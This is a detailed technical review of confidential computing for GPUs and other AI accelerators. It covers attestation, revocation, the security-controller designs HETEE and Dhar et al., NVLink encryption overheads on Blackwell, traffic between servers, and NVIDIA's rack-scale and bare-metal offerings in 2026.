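The suggested fixes are to move Fabric Manager into a virtual machine that tenants can attest, sign the routing tables, and eventually use TDISP, the standard for connecting trusted devices to a CVM. The July 2026 version of the draft by Kostal and colleagues still does not solve the problem, because it assumes that GPUs will not share confidential data over NVLink, which rules out the large models that need several GPUs. NVIDIA publishes expected measurements for its networking products, according to its *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. But firmware measurements alone would not show which routes a provider had programmed into a switch.

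Renting all eight GPUs keeps other tenants off the switches, but the provider still controls the switches. A job that fits on one GPU avoids this problem because it does not need them.

### Who runs the verifier

If the provider ran the verifier on ordinary servers, it could approve its own machines. NVIDIA therefore tells customers to set up the verifier and key broker in a trusted environment, which could be the tenant's own premises.

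Many tenants will use an attestation service instead. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its Remote Attestation Service, the service runs in an attested enclave in the cloud. NVIDIA collects users' IP addresses and the unique identities of their GPUs. Wang and colleagues similarly warn that combined attestation through a CPU maker could let it learn the identities, firmware details and security policies of another company's accelerators. They recommend attesting the CPU and the accelerator separately, or using cryptographic methods that hide the details.

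An outage or delay at a remote service can also stop a job from starting. Intel warns that if NVIDIA's service is down, Intel's combined service returns an error instead of a token, and that a long delay can cause the nonce to expire. Intel also offers local checking of the GPU's evidence, which removes one call to NVIDIA. The local verifier still needs NVIDIA's expected values and revocation data, so even a tenant that runs every check in-house depends on the chip makers.

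### Updates and revocation

A firmware update changes a device's measurements, so the verifier needs new expected values before it can approve the device. If the provider installs the update before the verifier has those values, the tenant's jobs may fail to restart even though nothing is wrong.

NVIDIA can revoke a single device's certificate to exclude that GPU, for example if someone has stolen its attestation key. It can also revoke the certificate behind a set of expected values, which withdraws a firmware or driver version from every GPU that uses it. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* tells users of a revoked version to switch to one that NVIDIA has not revoked. Revocation matters more because some certificates practically never expire. In Intel's sample result, the GPU certificates run until the year 9999, while those for the expected driver and firmware values expire in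 2027.

Intel grades CPU firmware rather than giving it a simple pass or fail. In an illustrative token from Kostal and colleagues, a CPU is approved with the status "OutOfDate", and two Intel security advisories are listed as the reason. A tenant should therefore not rely on the overall verdict alone. Rejecting outdated firmware immediately could shut down the tenant's service until the provider installs the update, but accepting it means running on a machine with publicly known flaws. On AMD's processors, the signing key depends on both the chip and the firmware version, which prevents old firmware from being presented as new.

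Revocation does not affect a job that is already running. If NVIDIA revokes a GPU at noon, a CVM that received its key at eleven still has the key. The tenant can limit the risk by repeating attestation regularly and issuing new keys, but tokens can be slow to expire, and the one in the draft is valid for eight hours. Cutting off a GPU mid-job is also disruptive. According to NVIDIA, if the "ready" setting that records a successful attestation returns to zero, the driver will not load again until someone resets the entire virtual machine.

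### What a measurement leaves out

A matching hash shows which code the CVM loaded, but that code can still have flaws. The hash will not change if an attacker exploits one after the program starts, because the CPU measured the program beforehand.

Reading the source code helps only if the tenant can connect it to the hash. For that, independent reviewers must be able to compile the source into exactly the same file, which many build tools do not guarantee. Outsiders cannot do this for NVIDIA's closed firmware, so a matching hash shows only that the GPU is running a version that NVIDIA released.

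A valid attestation report also does not show where the machine is. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) points out that AMD and Intel exclude sophisticated physical attacks from their threat models, so users have to trust the location of the host. A genuine chip in an attacker's workshop could produce the same signed report as one in a guarded data centre. A tenant worried about physical attacks needs separate evidence of which building the machine is in and who has physical access to it.

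## Protecting accelerators that have no enclave of their own

A tenant can safely use an ordinary accelerator only if something outside the accelerator stops the provider and other tenants from accessing it. Two research groups have proposed a security controller that encrypts traffic, blocks outsiders and resets the accelerators between jobs. The earlier design, HETEE, had an average throughput overhead of about 12% for inference and 10% for training, but it more than doubled the time for a single inference task. The later design slowed its test jobs by 1.5 to 5% on average. The AI models tested were all small image-recognition networks, so the results are weak evidence about large language models.

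### Mixed fleets

Most server CPUs can now create enclaves, but few accelerators can. Chrapek and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs were the only accelerators with enclaves entering the market on a large scale. In June 2026, Schambach and colleagues listed NVIDIA's H100, H200, GB100 and GB200 and Graphcore's IPU as examples of accelerators with enclaves, and Google has since introduced a confidential TPU. Data centres still contain many older devices, and a software update cannot give them enclaves. According to *Enabling Low-Cost Secure Computing on Untrusted In-Memory Architectures* (2025), most existing accelerators lack the root of trust that attestation requires.

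A tenant could run the job in a CPU enclave instead of using these devices, but the slowdown varies widely between networks. In their 2022 preprint, Dhar and colleagues compared a CPU with 64 logical cores against one simulated core of a Huawei Ascend NPU. The two were about equally fast on ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, with 16 images per batch, but the CPU was more than 180 times slower on one version of YOLO V3, which finds objects in pictures.

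Cryptography can also protect the data. In multi-party computation, the CPU splits the data into pieces that reveal nothing separately, and the accelerator works on its own piece without holding the real data. Zhu and colleagues consider such methods too slow for heavy work because they require extra computation and communication. Slalom keeps part of a neural network in an SGX enclave and sends the large matrix calculations to an ordinary GPU. Zhu and colleagues object that dividing a network this way makes it less accurate.

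### HETEE: moving GPUs in and out of a protected zone

HETEE connects a host server, a security controller and a group of ordinary accelerators through a PCIe switch. Whichever processor uses the switch's management port controls which devices each computer can access, and in HETEE that processor is the security controller. When nobody needs protection, the controller lets the host use the GPUs directly. When a tenant requests a protected job, the controller reconfigures the switch to hide a GPU from the host, then clears that GPU.

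The tenant first attests the controller's firmware and software. The GPUs don't sign anything, so the tenant relies on the controller to have cleared them properly. The tenant then sends three kinds of message through a queue in the controller's memory. A configuration task requests a number and type of accelerators, a command task contains the encrypted program, and data tasks contain the encrypted inputs. The controller decrypts and checks each message, runs the program on the GPU and returns encrypted results. The host only passes messages along, so it does not need an enclave.

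Clearing all data from a GPU is difficult. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research that found four out of five cleanup methods left readable data in GPU memory. They timed several methods on an NVIDIA Titan X. CUDA's own reset command took 71 milliseconds but freed only the current program's resources. Overwriting the 12 gigabytes of main memory took 44 milliseconds, local memory took another 50, and the registers and caches took about 0.1 in total. Cutting the power was the most thorough method, but it took minutes. The researchers suggest combining overwriting with CUDA's commands, but acknowledge that a complete cleanup needs the chip maker's help because software cannot reach every part of a GPU.

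HETEE lets tenants take turns on a GPU but never runs two tenants' jobs on it at once. Data travels unencrypted between the controller and the GPUs, so they must all sit inside a tamper-resistant box. The suggested protections include locks, wire mesh that detects when someone opens the case, and circuits that destroy themselves when the mesh detects this.

In the 2019 version, the controller ran Linux, the GPU driver, CUDA and the machine-learning framework. In *Enabling Rack-scale Confidential Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (2020), Zhu, Hou and colleagues moved most of this software onto small servers inside the protected device. Each enclave gets one of these servers and its own accelerators, and the controller keeps only a thin layer of security software. Dhar and colleagues call the small servers "proxy nodes".

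### How much HETEE slowed neural networks

The 2019 prototype used a server with four NVIDIA Tesla M40 GPUs. The controller was a circuit board with an FPGA and two 600-megahertz Arm cores. The researchers could not find a GPU driver that would run on the board, so the controller decrypted each job and sent it back to the host, which ran the GPU software. This gave a reasonable estimate of HETEE's speed, but the host could read everything.

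Zhu and colleagues tested six image-recognition networks with 5 to 138 million weights, in batches of 16, 32 and 64 images. They report an average throughput overhead of 12.34% for inference and 9.87% for training, compared with the same server unprotected. The inference figure measures how much faster the unprotected server was. As a share of the unprotected server's throughput, the loss across the same 18 inference results averages about 9.5%.

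The individual figures vary widely around the averages. The table gives inference throughput with HETEE as a share of the unprotected throughput on the same number of GPUs, calculated from their results.

| Network | Images per batch | One GPU | Four GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 16 | 60% | 39% |
| AlexNet | 64 | 94% | 79% |
| GoogLeNet | 16 | 74% | 50% |
| GoogLeNet | 64 | 94% | 87% |
| ResNet152 | 16 | 93% | 88% |
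| ResNet152 | 64 | 97% | 94% |

Each batch has to pass through the controller, which takes time even when the GPU has little computing to do. A network that processes each batch quickly, such as AlexNet, leaves its GPUs waiting for the next one. The larger ResNets keep a GPU busy for longer. For the three that the researchers tested, the unprotected server was only about 3% faster on average when using one GPU.

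HETEE had a much larger effect on the time for a single inference task, which rose by 121.4% on average. Some of the increase came from the prototype's detour through the host, which took up 14.6% of the total time. Without the detour, a task would still have taken almost 90% longer than on the unprotected server. Waiting in queues also added time, which the researchers think they could reduce.

For the 2020 version, Zhu and colleagues report a throughput overhead of at most 2.17% for inference and 0.95% for training on ResNet152. The average overheads in 2019 were much higher, but ResNet152 was already one of the least affected networks then, losing between 1 and 7% of its inference throughput on one GPU, depending on the batch size.

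The 2019 paper also estimates that protecting eight GPUs would take $2,779 of extra hardware, about 4% of what eight NVIDIA V100 GPUs cost at the time. The estimate covers the controller, the circuit boards and two switch chips, but not the tamper-resistant box.

### Five arrangements for a mixed data centre

Dhar and colleagues wanted a system that could cover many racks and also use devices that have enclaves. They compared five arrangements, listed below with the definitions from the 2024 paper.

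| Arrangement | What passes through the controller | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary servers, each managing its own accelerators, behind a controller | All traffic | The tenant must trust each server's operating system; hard to extend beyond one rack |
| Ordinary accelerators connected directly to a controller | All traffic | The controller is a bottleneck and a single point of failure |
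| A mixture of devices with and without enclaves, all managed by a controller | Traffic for both kinds of device | The controller still handles data that enclaves could protect themselves |
| Enclaves on every device | There is no controller | Most existing accelerators cannot do this |
| Hybrid: enclaves communicate directly, and a controller guards the other devices | Only traffic to and from devices without enclaves | Each rack with unprotected devices needs a controller and a sealed container |

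HETEE is an example of the arrangement with ordinary servers. Dhar and colleagues think that putting an enclave on every device would be best for security and growth, but that it is unrealistic while older hardware remains in use. They chose the hybrid because it treats each device according to what it can do. A provider that replaces an old NPU with one that has an enclave can connect the new one directly, which reduces the controller's workload over time.

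### How the controller protects a job

Each controller shares a sealed container with the unprotected devices in its rack. The controller has one set of buffers for encrypted data exchanged with the data centre and another for plaintext exchanged with the devices. Every job needs at least one CPU enclave, normally a CVM, to run the main program. The tenant must also set the amount of memory and the number of devices in advance.

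Suppose a job uses a CVM, two ordinary NPUs, A and B, in one rack, and a third, C, in another. The provider's management software chooses the NPUs. The controller in the first rack looks up A and B in its routing table, which lists every device in use and the job it belongs to. If both are free, the controller cuts their power so that they restart with factory settings, and adds their details to the combined attestation report. Once the tenant approves the report, the controller enters A and B in the routing table with the job's secret key. This locks them to the job, so the management software can no longer give them to anyone else. The controller in the second rack does the same for C.

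The protection then depends on where the data is going.

| Route | Protection |
|---|---|
| CVM to A | The CVM encrypts the data, and the first controller decrypts it inside the container |
| A to B | The first controller checks that both belong to the same job, then passes the data on unencrypted |
| CVM to C | The first controller forwards the encrypted data unopened, and the second controller decrypts it |
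| A to C | The first controller encrypts the data, and the second controller decrypts it |
| CVM to an accelerator with its own enclave | The two enclaves encrypt the data themselves, without a controller |

Encrypting traffic between A and B would add no protection because their data never leaves the container. The controller identifies each device by its physical connection, so A cannot be mistaken for another tenant's NPU. It also gives each device a separate part of the plaintext buffer, so one device cannot read another's data there. The two controllers share the job's key but do not need to synchronize their routing tables.

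When the job ends, the CVM sends a termination command. The controllers cut the power to A, B and C again, delete their entries and report all three as free. A controller also deletes the entries if the CVM disconnects or stops responding. Sensors watch the container for pressure and vibration, and any sign of tampering triggers a reset that wipes the devices.

An ordinary accelerator has no internal barriers between users, so the controller never lets two tenants share one. A tenant whose job needs only a tenth of the accelerator still has to rent all of it. Accelerators with enclaves can serve several tenants at once if their hardware keeps the enclaves apart.

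The power reset might leave altered firmware in place, and it could also be slow. If every reset took minutes, as Zhu and colleagues found for a full power-off, it would add noticeably to the time needed for short jobs.

### The prototype

For the 2022 preprint, Dhar and colleagues wrote the controller as a program for an ordinary CPU. They report overheads of 0.42 to 8%, but not all of these are for the controller. The 0.42% is how much longer UNet, an image network, took to run on a simulated NPU to which they had added enclave hardware.

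By 2024 they had designed a chip that measures 0.46 square millimetres in a 28-nanometre process, an older manufacturing technology, and runs at 870 megahertz. It contains an AES-GCM engine, 64 kilobytes of buffers and a routing table with room for 1,024 devices. A separate FPGA handled attestation and the adding and removal of devices, so the chip's area covers only the part that handles traffic. The researchers took the chip as far as a detailed layout and used its estimated timing in their tests.

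Dhar and colleagues report an average overhead of 1.5 to 5% across three kinds of work, each controlled from a CVM on an AMD processor.

| Work | Device behind the controller | Increase in time |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and writing files in 4-kilobyte blocks | Simulated SSD | 1.84% in sequence, 1.94% in random order |
| Looking up and changing database records | Ordinary server running the Redis database | 3.6% for lookups, 4.37% for changes |
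| Recognising images | Huawei Atlas 200 NPU board | At most 5.3%, for ResNet-34 with 16 images per batch |

The three parts never ran as one system. In the storage test, the researchers recorded the CVM's requests, passed the recording through the model of the chip and gave the result to an SSD simulator. For image recognition, they added up the delays from each part. They could not attach the NPU directly to the CVM because the NPU could not access the CVM's encrypted memory.

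This method can still give a fair estimate when the delays are small and separate. The NPU took 11.76 milliseconds to process a batch of 16 images, so the 5.3% overhead is about 0.6 milliseconds. The paper attributes 11.28 microseconds of this to the controller, but that is roughly how long one image takes to pass through the chip, and 16 would take closer to 0.2 milliseconds. By either figure, the controller adds less than half of the overhead. The CVM's own encryption probably accounts for much of the rest.

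### Why the results may not carry over to large models

Image recognition suits this design because the NPU does a lot of computing for each image it receives. The models are also small. ResNet-34 takes up about 100 megabytes in compiled form, while a language model with 7 billion weights takes up roughly 14 gigabytes. Dhar and colleagues treat loading a model as a one-time overhead for the tenant, which is reasonable for a service that runs for days but less so for one that restarts often.

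Training would put much more strain on the controller, because accelerators that share a training job have to combine their gradients after every batch. Suppose eight NPUs behind one controller train the 7-billion-weight model, whose gradients take up 14 gigabytes. Ring all-reduce takes fourteen steps, and the NPUs together send 14 gigabytes in each, or 196 gigabytes in total. The chip can handle about 13 gigabytes per second, so if all the gradients passed through it, each exchange would take about 15 seconds, even without encryption.

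Several chips could share this load. In 2022, Dhar and colleagues also described a faster method, in which the controller checks once that two devices belong to the same job and then lets them read each other's memory directly. The 2024 paper describes only copying through the controller's buffers. Neither version includes a test of several accelerators training one model.

### How many accelerators can one controller serve?

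In a 2024 paper, Dhar and colleagues calculated from data rates that one controller chip can support up to 2,236 NPUs at once. An NPU running RetinaNet, an object-detection network, needs 30.68 milliseconds per image and can therefore take in only 5.41 megabytes per second. Together, 2,236 such NPUs would take in about 12.1 gigabytes per second, close to the chip's maximum.

The number is highest for RetinaNet because it is the slowest network tested. With ResNet-34, which processes images much faster, the same chip could keep only 53 to 90 NPUs busy. Most of the other results follow the same arithmetic, but the one for UNet appears to be ten times too low.

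The calculation also assumes that each image is a compressed file of about 170 kilobytes. RetinaNet uses images of 800 by 800 pixels, which take up 1.92 megabytes uncompressed at one byte per colour value. If the CVM decompressed the images before sending them, the chip could supply fewer than 200 NPUs.

Other parts of the system would reach their limits sooner. The routing table has only 1,024 entries, so it could not hold 2,236 devices. According to the paper, the number of PCIe lanes (the parallel connections that make up a link) also limits how many devices can connect. *DxPU*, a design for sharing GPUs across a data centre, puts the practical limit of a PCIe network at dozens of GPUs in a few racks. A provider could install more controllers, but then traffic between ordinary accelerators in different racks would need encryption.

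The increase in the maximum number of devices, from 912 in the 2022 preprint to 2,236, does not mean that the controller became faster. Dhar and colleagues based the earlier number on ResNet-34 and a 48-core processor, with each core supplying 19 devices. The 2024 chip supplies 90 devices on the same network, about as many as five of those cores, and its advantage is that it does so in a very small area.

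### Is the criticism of HETEE fair?

Dhar and colleagues present their design as an answer to HETEE's weaknesses. HETEE's own papers support some of their criticisms but not others.

HETEE makes tenants trust a lot of software. In the 2019 version, one Linux system handled every tenant's job and separated them with containers, so a serious flaw in it could have exposed them all. Zhu and colleagues left trimming Linux for later. *T-Edge* (2024), which presents a design for protecting FPGAs, criticises HETEE for including all of its hardware, firmware, operating system and supporting software in its trusted computing base. The 2020 version gives each enclave its own small server, which should limit the damage from a flaw, but the tenant still has to trust that server's operating system.

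A tenant of the newer design also relies on an operating system, the one in the CVM, but the tenant chooses it and it does not serve anyone else's job. Dhar and colleagues say they allow no CPU behind the controller, so that no operating system there needs to be trusted. Two of their three tests break this rule. The Redis database ran on an ordinary server behind the controller, and the NPU board has its own Arm processor.

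The criticism of HETEE's limited scale is also valid. Dhar and colleagues estimate that HETEE can cover one rack and about 60 nodes. It depends on PCIe switches, and each switch chip in the 2019 design has 97 lanes, enough for five GPUs at full width.

The 2024 paper says that GoogLeNet has "over 2× overhead" in HETEE, because all protected traffic goes through the controller. In the 2019 throughput results, GoogLeNet slowed that much only with four GPUs and batches of 16. With one GPU and batches of 64, it kept 94% of its normal throughput. The 2024 claim may instead refer to the time for a single inference task, which more than doubled on average across the six networks.

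The paper is less accurate about sharing. Dhar and colleagues say that HETEE cannot serve several tenants and that a provider cannot assign more accelerators to a server as needed. But Zhu and colleagues describe HETEE as doing both, with separate accelerators for each job and a pool from which the controller adds or removes GPUs. Their prototype used a simpler PCIe bridge, so they tested jobs on one, two and four GPUs without demonstrating the switching. Both designs give each ordinary accelerator to one tenant at a time, and the newer one improves on this only for devices with enclaves.

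Dhar and colleagues also call HETEE's hardened case impractical, yet they put their own controller and devices in a container with tamper sensors and cite HETEE as a precedent. The connections inside the container are unencrypted, so without it anyone with access to the rack could tap them.

Finally, as the paper points out, HETEE is hard to adopt because programs have to use its special task queue. The paper's own approach requires less work from programmers, since it needs only a small change to the device driver. However, replaying recorded traffic does not show that PyTorch would run unchanged on an NPU behind the controller.

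### Newer designs for existing accelerators

The survey by Wang and colleagues, published in February 2026, includes two designs from 2025 that aim to protect accelerators already in use. Like the design by Dhar and colleagues, ccAI adds a separate controller to the PCIe connection, with its own encryption engine and root of trust. The controller checks and encrypts individual PCIe packets, which are much the same for any accelerator, and a small program in the CVM handles the other end of the connection. The accelerator, its driver and the tenant's software therefore need no changes.

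XpuTEE protects GPUs without an extra device, using privileged software that runs on an Intel processor at the level normally reserved for the hypervisor. Honeycomb takes a similar approach on AMD processors. Software is cheaper to install than a controller in every rack, and the provider can update it. But neither design has an encryption engine next to the accelerator, so someone who taps the PCIe link could probably read the data.

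A provider's choice of design depends partly on its CPUs. ccAI, XpuTEE, Honeycomb and the design by Dhar and colleagues all need a CPU that can create enclaves. Of the designs for discrete accelerators that Wang and colleagues survey, they list only HETEE as suitable when neither the CPU nor the accelerator supports enclaves.

Older accelerators cannot use direct access through TDISP because they lack the security hardware it requires. Dhar and colleagues add that it works only for a device attached directly to the CVM's server. A job that uses accelerators in several racks would need another way to protect the traffic between them.

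## Protection across many accelerators and servers

Large models run on several GPUs, so a tenant has to protect the data that passes between GPUs as well as the data inside them. Blackwell GPUs can encrypt this traffic within a server of up to eight GPUs, which reduces the bandwidth between them by 11 to 18%. Between servers, confidential mode blocks the fast route from GPU to network. The two most detailed studies of Blackwell did not measure the slower route that replaces it. NVIDIA says its newest systems extend protection to a rack of 72 GPUs, but its product page gives no measurements.

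### Three ways of grouping GPUs

In single-GPU mode, each confidential virtual machine (CVM) gets one GPU and cannot use NVLink. NVIDIA began supporting several of these CVMs on one Hopper server in August 2025, so in principle eight tenants can share an eight-GPU machine, but each tenant's model has to fit on one GPU. A 70-billion-weight model takes up 140 gigabytes, which is too big for an H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. It fits on a B200, where Asad and Grunseid found 183 gigabytes usable with protection on or off.

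Protected PCIe is Hopper's mode for larger jobs. It gives one CVM all eight GPUs in the server and the four switch chips that connect them. NVIDIA supports no smaller group, so a tenant running the 70-billion-weight model would have to rent eight H100s even though two could hold it. NVIDIA says it removed NVLink encryption from this mode to improve performance, so the tenant relies on having sole use of the links. Attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs.

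The mode had other limits in August 2025. Programs could use only NVIDIA's own communication library, and NVIDIA's profiling tools did not work. To get new encryption keys for the CPU link, a tenant had to shut down the CVM and start another, which would interrupt a long training run.

Blackwell lets several tenants share the switches. On a server with eight B300s, Yin and Wang found fifteen predefined partitions: one with all eight GPUs, two with four each, four with two each and eight with one each. The provider activates a partition before the tenant's CVM starts, which takes 10 to 20 seconds.

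| Mode | GPUs per tenant | Traffic between the tenant's GPUs | Other tenants on the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single GPU | 1 | None | Yes, one per remaining GPU |
| Protected PCIe (Hopper) | 8 | Unencrypted NVLink | No |
| Partitions (Blackwell) | 1, 2, 4 or 8 | Encrypted NVLink | Yes, on the remaining partitions |

Partitions waste fewer GPUs than Protected PCIe, but a tenant who needs five still has to take eight. If the provider puts two single-GPU tenants in different halves of the server, it can no longer offer a four-GPU partition, even though six GPUs are idle.

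Under Protected PCIe, the tenant's CVM controls the switches. When tenants share a partitioned server, the provider runs the switch-control software instead, and tenants cannot yet attest it.

Yin and Wang ran GPU work only in two-GPU partitions. They also started two four-GPU tenants side by side, and all the GPUs passed attestation, but a software problem prevented CUDA programs from running. Asad and Grunseid have since run language models on four and eight B200s in confidential mode, so the larger groups work, but neither team has shown two four-GPU tenants computing at the same time.

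A provider's software may prevent tenants from sharing a server even where the hardware allows it. NVIDIA's system for confidential containers runs each group of containers in its own protected virtual machine. A draft of *Supported Platforms*, NVIDIA's list of hardware for that system, requires all the GPUs on a host to be assigned to one virtual machine, so a provider following that rule could not divide an eight-GPU server among tenants.

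### Encrypting NVLink

Blackwell's NVLink connections contain hardware that encrypts outgoing data and decrypts incoming data. A contributor to the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* says this encryption runs at or near the full speed of the link. Software support came later. Another contributor started a CVM with eight GPUs and found that NVLink did not appear in it, but a later post confirms that eight-GPU B200 systems work with version 590 of NVIDIA's driver.

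Asad and Grunseid measured the effect on four B200s attached to the same CPU. They tested data transfers between GPUs through both the copy engines and the cores that run kernels. They also tested all-reduce and all-to-all. In all-to-all, every GPU sends different data to every other GPU. Mixture-of-experts models use this operation to send tokens to the right experts.

| Test on four B200s | Protection off | Protection on | Change |
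|---|---|---|---|
| Reading through copy engines, GB/s | 9,170 | 8,070 | −12.0% |
| Writing through copy engines, GB/s | 9,292 | 8,278 | −10.9% |
| Writing both ways through copy engines, GB/s | 18,471 | 16,411 | −11.2% |
| Reading through cores, GB/s | 9,388 | 7,693 | −18.0% |
| Writing through cores, GB/s | 8,591 | 7,017 | −18.3% |
| All-reduce, GB/s | 185 | 156 | −16% |
| All-to-all, GB/s | 149 | 130 | −13% |
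| Median delay for a small write, µs | 3.7 | 14.5 | 3.9 times as long |

Asad and Grunseid report a loss of about 10% for both all-reduce and all-to-all, but the speeds they report imply losses of 16% and 13%. They explain the 10% figure by saying that these operations send data in a continuous stream, which hides some of the delay on each transfer. The recalculated losses weaken that explanation, because they fall between the results for copy engines and those for cores.

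The first five rows are probably totals across all GPU pairs. Four GPUs form twelve pairs if each direction counts separately, so writing through the copy engines would run at about 774 GB/s per pair with protection off and 690 GB/s with it on. At those speeds, a 1-gigabyte transfer would take 1.29 milliseconds without protection and 1.45 with it.

The proportional slowdown is much larger for small writes, each of which takes about 11 microseconds longer regardless of the link's speed. If a model had to make 100 of these writes one after another to produce a token, that token would take about 1.1 milliseconds longer. Asad and Grunseid consider this delay the main problem for mixture-of-experts models, which send many small messages between GPUs.

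Asad and Grunseid turned all of the protection on or off together, so their tests do not isolate the overhead of encryption. Confidential mode also disables multicast, in which a GPU sends a message once and the switch copies it to several other GPUs, so some programs have to use slower methods. Encryption may be one reason multicast is disabled, since the switch would have to copy a message meant for a single recipient. There must be at least one other reason, because NVIDIA also lists multicast as unsupported in Protected PCIe, where NVLink traffic is unencrypted.

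Yin and Wang measured 510 GB/s from one GPU to the other inside a confidential partition of two B300s. They did not repeat the test with protection off, so the result does not show how much encryption slows transfers on a B300. The measured speed is well below the 690 GB/s estimated for a pair of B200s, possibly because the two teams used different test programs.

Even so, 510 GB/s is about 45 times as fast as the encrypted path from the CPU to one B300 when a program uses that path in the ordinary way. A tenant can therefore move data much faster by keeping it on the GPUs and sending it over NVLink. When Yin and Wang turned NVLink off, NVIDIA's communication library fell back on ordinary network software and transferred data at only about 10 MB/s. At that speed, sending the 14 GB of weights in a 7-billion-weight model would take more than 23 minutes, compared with less than 0.03 seconds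 at 510 GB/s.

### From one server to the next

In an eight-GPU server, NVLink connects only GPUs within the machine. Training clusters connect many of these servers through network cards, usually with GPUDirect RDMA. This lets a network card read data directly from GPU memory and send it to another server, where a second card writes it into the receiving GPU's memory, so neither server's CPU handles the data.

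Confidential mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA because the GPU's firewall keeps outside devices, including network cards, out of protected memory. NVIDIA listed GPUDirect RDMA as incompatible with both single-GPU mode and Protected PCIe in August 2025, and Asad and Grunseid found it still blocked on their B200 system in 2026.

Data for another server therefore has to pass through both CPUs:

1. The sending GPU encrypts the data and places it in a bounce buffer.
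2. The CVM decrypts it, encrypts it again with a key for the network and hands it to the network card.
3. The CVM on the second server decrypts it and encrypts it for the receiving GPU.
4. The receiving GPU fetches the data from a bounce buffer and decrypts it.

The CPUs perform four of the six encryption and decryption steps. Asad and Grunseid add that CVMs on their system do not support pinned memory, which the operating system keeps in a fixed place so that devices can copy it quickly. Network software normally depends on pinned memory for speed.

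As a rough estimate, a 400-gigabit network card, which can carry 50 GB/s, could send 14 GB of gradients directly in 0.28 seconds. Asad and Grunseid measured between 10 and 11 GB/s on the encrypted path between a B200 and its CPU. At that rate, the transfer would take about 1.4 seconds if the data moved in a continuous stream, or about 3 seconds if each stage had to finish before the next began. Using several CUDA contexts, as Yin and Wang did to reach 34 GB/s, could cut this to about 0.4 seconds, but only if the CPUs could also keep up with encryption for the network.

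The effect of a slow connection between servers depends on how the tenant divides the work. With data parallelism, it could delay every training step. It should slow training less with pipeline parallelism, which sends less data between servers. A tenant could therefore use tensor parallelism among the GPUs inside each server, where NVLink is fast, and pipeline parallelism between servers.

Some inference services also run prefill on one group of servers and decoding on another, and send the KV cache across the network for each request. At 10 GB/s, a 20 GB cache would take 2 seconds to arrive, and the user would be waiting for most of that time. Asad and Grunseid expect this arrangement to be harder to run in confidential mode but did not test it.

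Yin and Wang also left traffic between servers for future work. Neither paper shows how quickly two confidential servers can exchange data, or what happens when eight GPUs in one server compete for the same CPUs. Asad and Grunseid expect direct transfers to become possible once both the GPU and the network card support TDISP. Until then, the simplest way to avoid the detour is to connect more GPUs with NVLink.

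### Protection for a whole rack

NVIDIA's NVL72 systems extend NVLink to 72 GPUs in a rack. On its product page for confidential computing, NVIDIA says the Vera Rubin version forms a single "security domain" of 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 Vera CPUs and the links between them. It also claims performance close to that of an unencrypted rack.

This could remove much of the need to send data between servers. A B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so a rack of 72 GPUs with that much each would have about 20.7 terabytes, roughly ten times the size of a model with a trillion two-byte weights. A company could run such a model inside one rack and keep all the traffic between GPUs on NVLink. The largest training jobs use many racks, so they would still need the network.

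NVIDIA does not give figures for the rack or explain what "near-unencrypted" means. The B200 results are a reason for caution, since small writes between GPUs took almost four times as long, and running a large model across 72 GPUs could involve many such writes. NVIDIA may have reduced the delay in Rubin, but a buyer cannot tell from the product page.

Jiemian News' *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that NVIDIA extended confidential computing in October 2026 to its previous generation of racks, Grace Blackwell NVL72, and to Rubin servers with eight GPUs. The Grace CPU in the older rack uses Arm's architecture, so it has neither Intel's TDX nor AMD's SEV-SNP. NVIDIA's product page does not explain what protects data in the CPU's memory, so a tenant should ask.

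According to VentureBeat, AMD concentrates on open standards for connecting accelerators with its competing Helios rack, while NVIDIA builds confidential computing into every component.

### Confidential Bare Metal

A bare-metal server is a physical machine that a provider rents to one tenant without running a hypervisor. On 21 October 2026, NVIDIA introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which applies its GPU protection to these servers. Jiemian News reports that NVIDIA designed it for developers of frontier models who want to use other companies' data centres while managing their own software. NVIDIA says these tenants "operate and verify the environment themselves" and that the provider is outside the trusted area.

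On a server with CVMs, the provider runs the hypervisor, assigns the GPUs and configures the switches. With Confidential Bare Metal, the tenant takes over the server's software, presumably including the program that configures the switches. The provider also can no longer observe the job from the hypervisor.

The provider still controls the building, the electricity and the network. It may also control the baseboard management controller used for remote maintenance, and it has had physical access to the machine before the tenant arrives. This control matters more on bare metal than with a CVM. A CVM is designed to stay safe even if the server's boot firmware is malicious, because the CPU keeps that firmware out of the enclave. An operating system that runs directly on the server has no such protection from the firmware.

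The tenant could address this by also attesting the boot firmware, or by creating its own CVM on the rented server. NVIDIA's product page does not describe which method Confidential Bare Metal uses, or how a tenant can be sure that the management controller is harmless. These are the most important questions to settle before relying on the product, because NVIDIA's main promise is that it excludes the provider.

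Cloud Watch's *さくらインターネットとAcompany、ソブリンAIの実現に向け国内データセンターのGPU環境を利用したAI処理の検証に成功* (2026) describes a trial of the second approach by two Japanese companies, Acompany and the cloud provider Sakura Internet. They turned on TDX and NVIDIA's confidential mode in Sakura's bare-metal H200 service, then ran inference on the GPU while keeping the data hidden from the data centre's operators. The trial shows that a tenant can use bare metal and a CPU enclave together.

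Confidential Bare Metal makes most sense for a company that can fill whole servers. A smaller tenant who needs one or two GPUs would pay for many idle ones and have to run software that the provider normally manages.

### What tenants can rent in late 2026

Protection for a single GPU is the easiest to find. Alibaba Cloud documents an instance that combines TDX with a GPU in confidential mode. ASCII's *Google Cloud Expands Confidential Computing for AI Workloads Globally* (2026) reports that a newer option, Google's confidential G4 machines with NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000, became available in preview in all of Google's regions. These cards have no NVLink, and NVIDIA's draft lists them as supported only in single-GPU mode, so they suit models that fit in one card's 96 gigabytes of memory.

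Fewer companies offer protected groups of GPUs. NVIDIA's draft list shows the B200 and B300 as supported with several GPUs per virtual machine. BriefGlance's *Corvex Achieves Confidential Computing Milestone on NVIDIA HGX B200 Systems* reports that Corvex, an AI cloud company, put B200 servers with encrypted traffic between GPUs into production in March 2026. The report appears to rest on Corvex's own announcement, so a customer should confirm the details through attestation.

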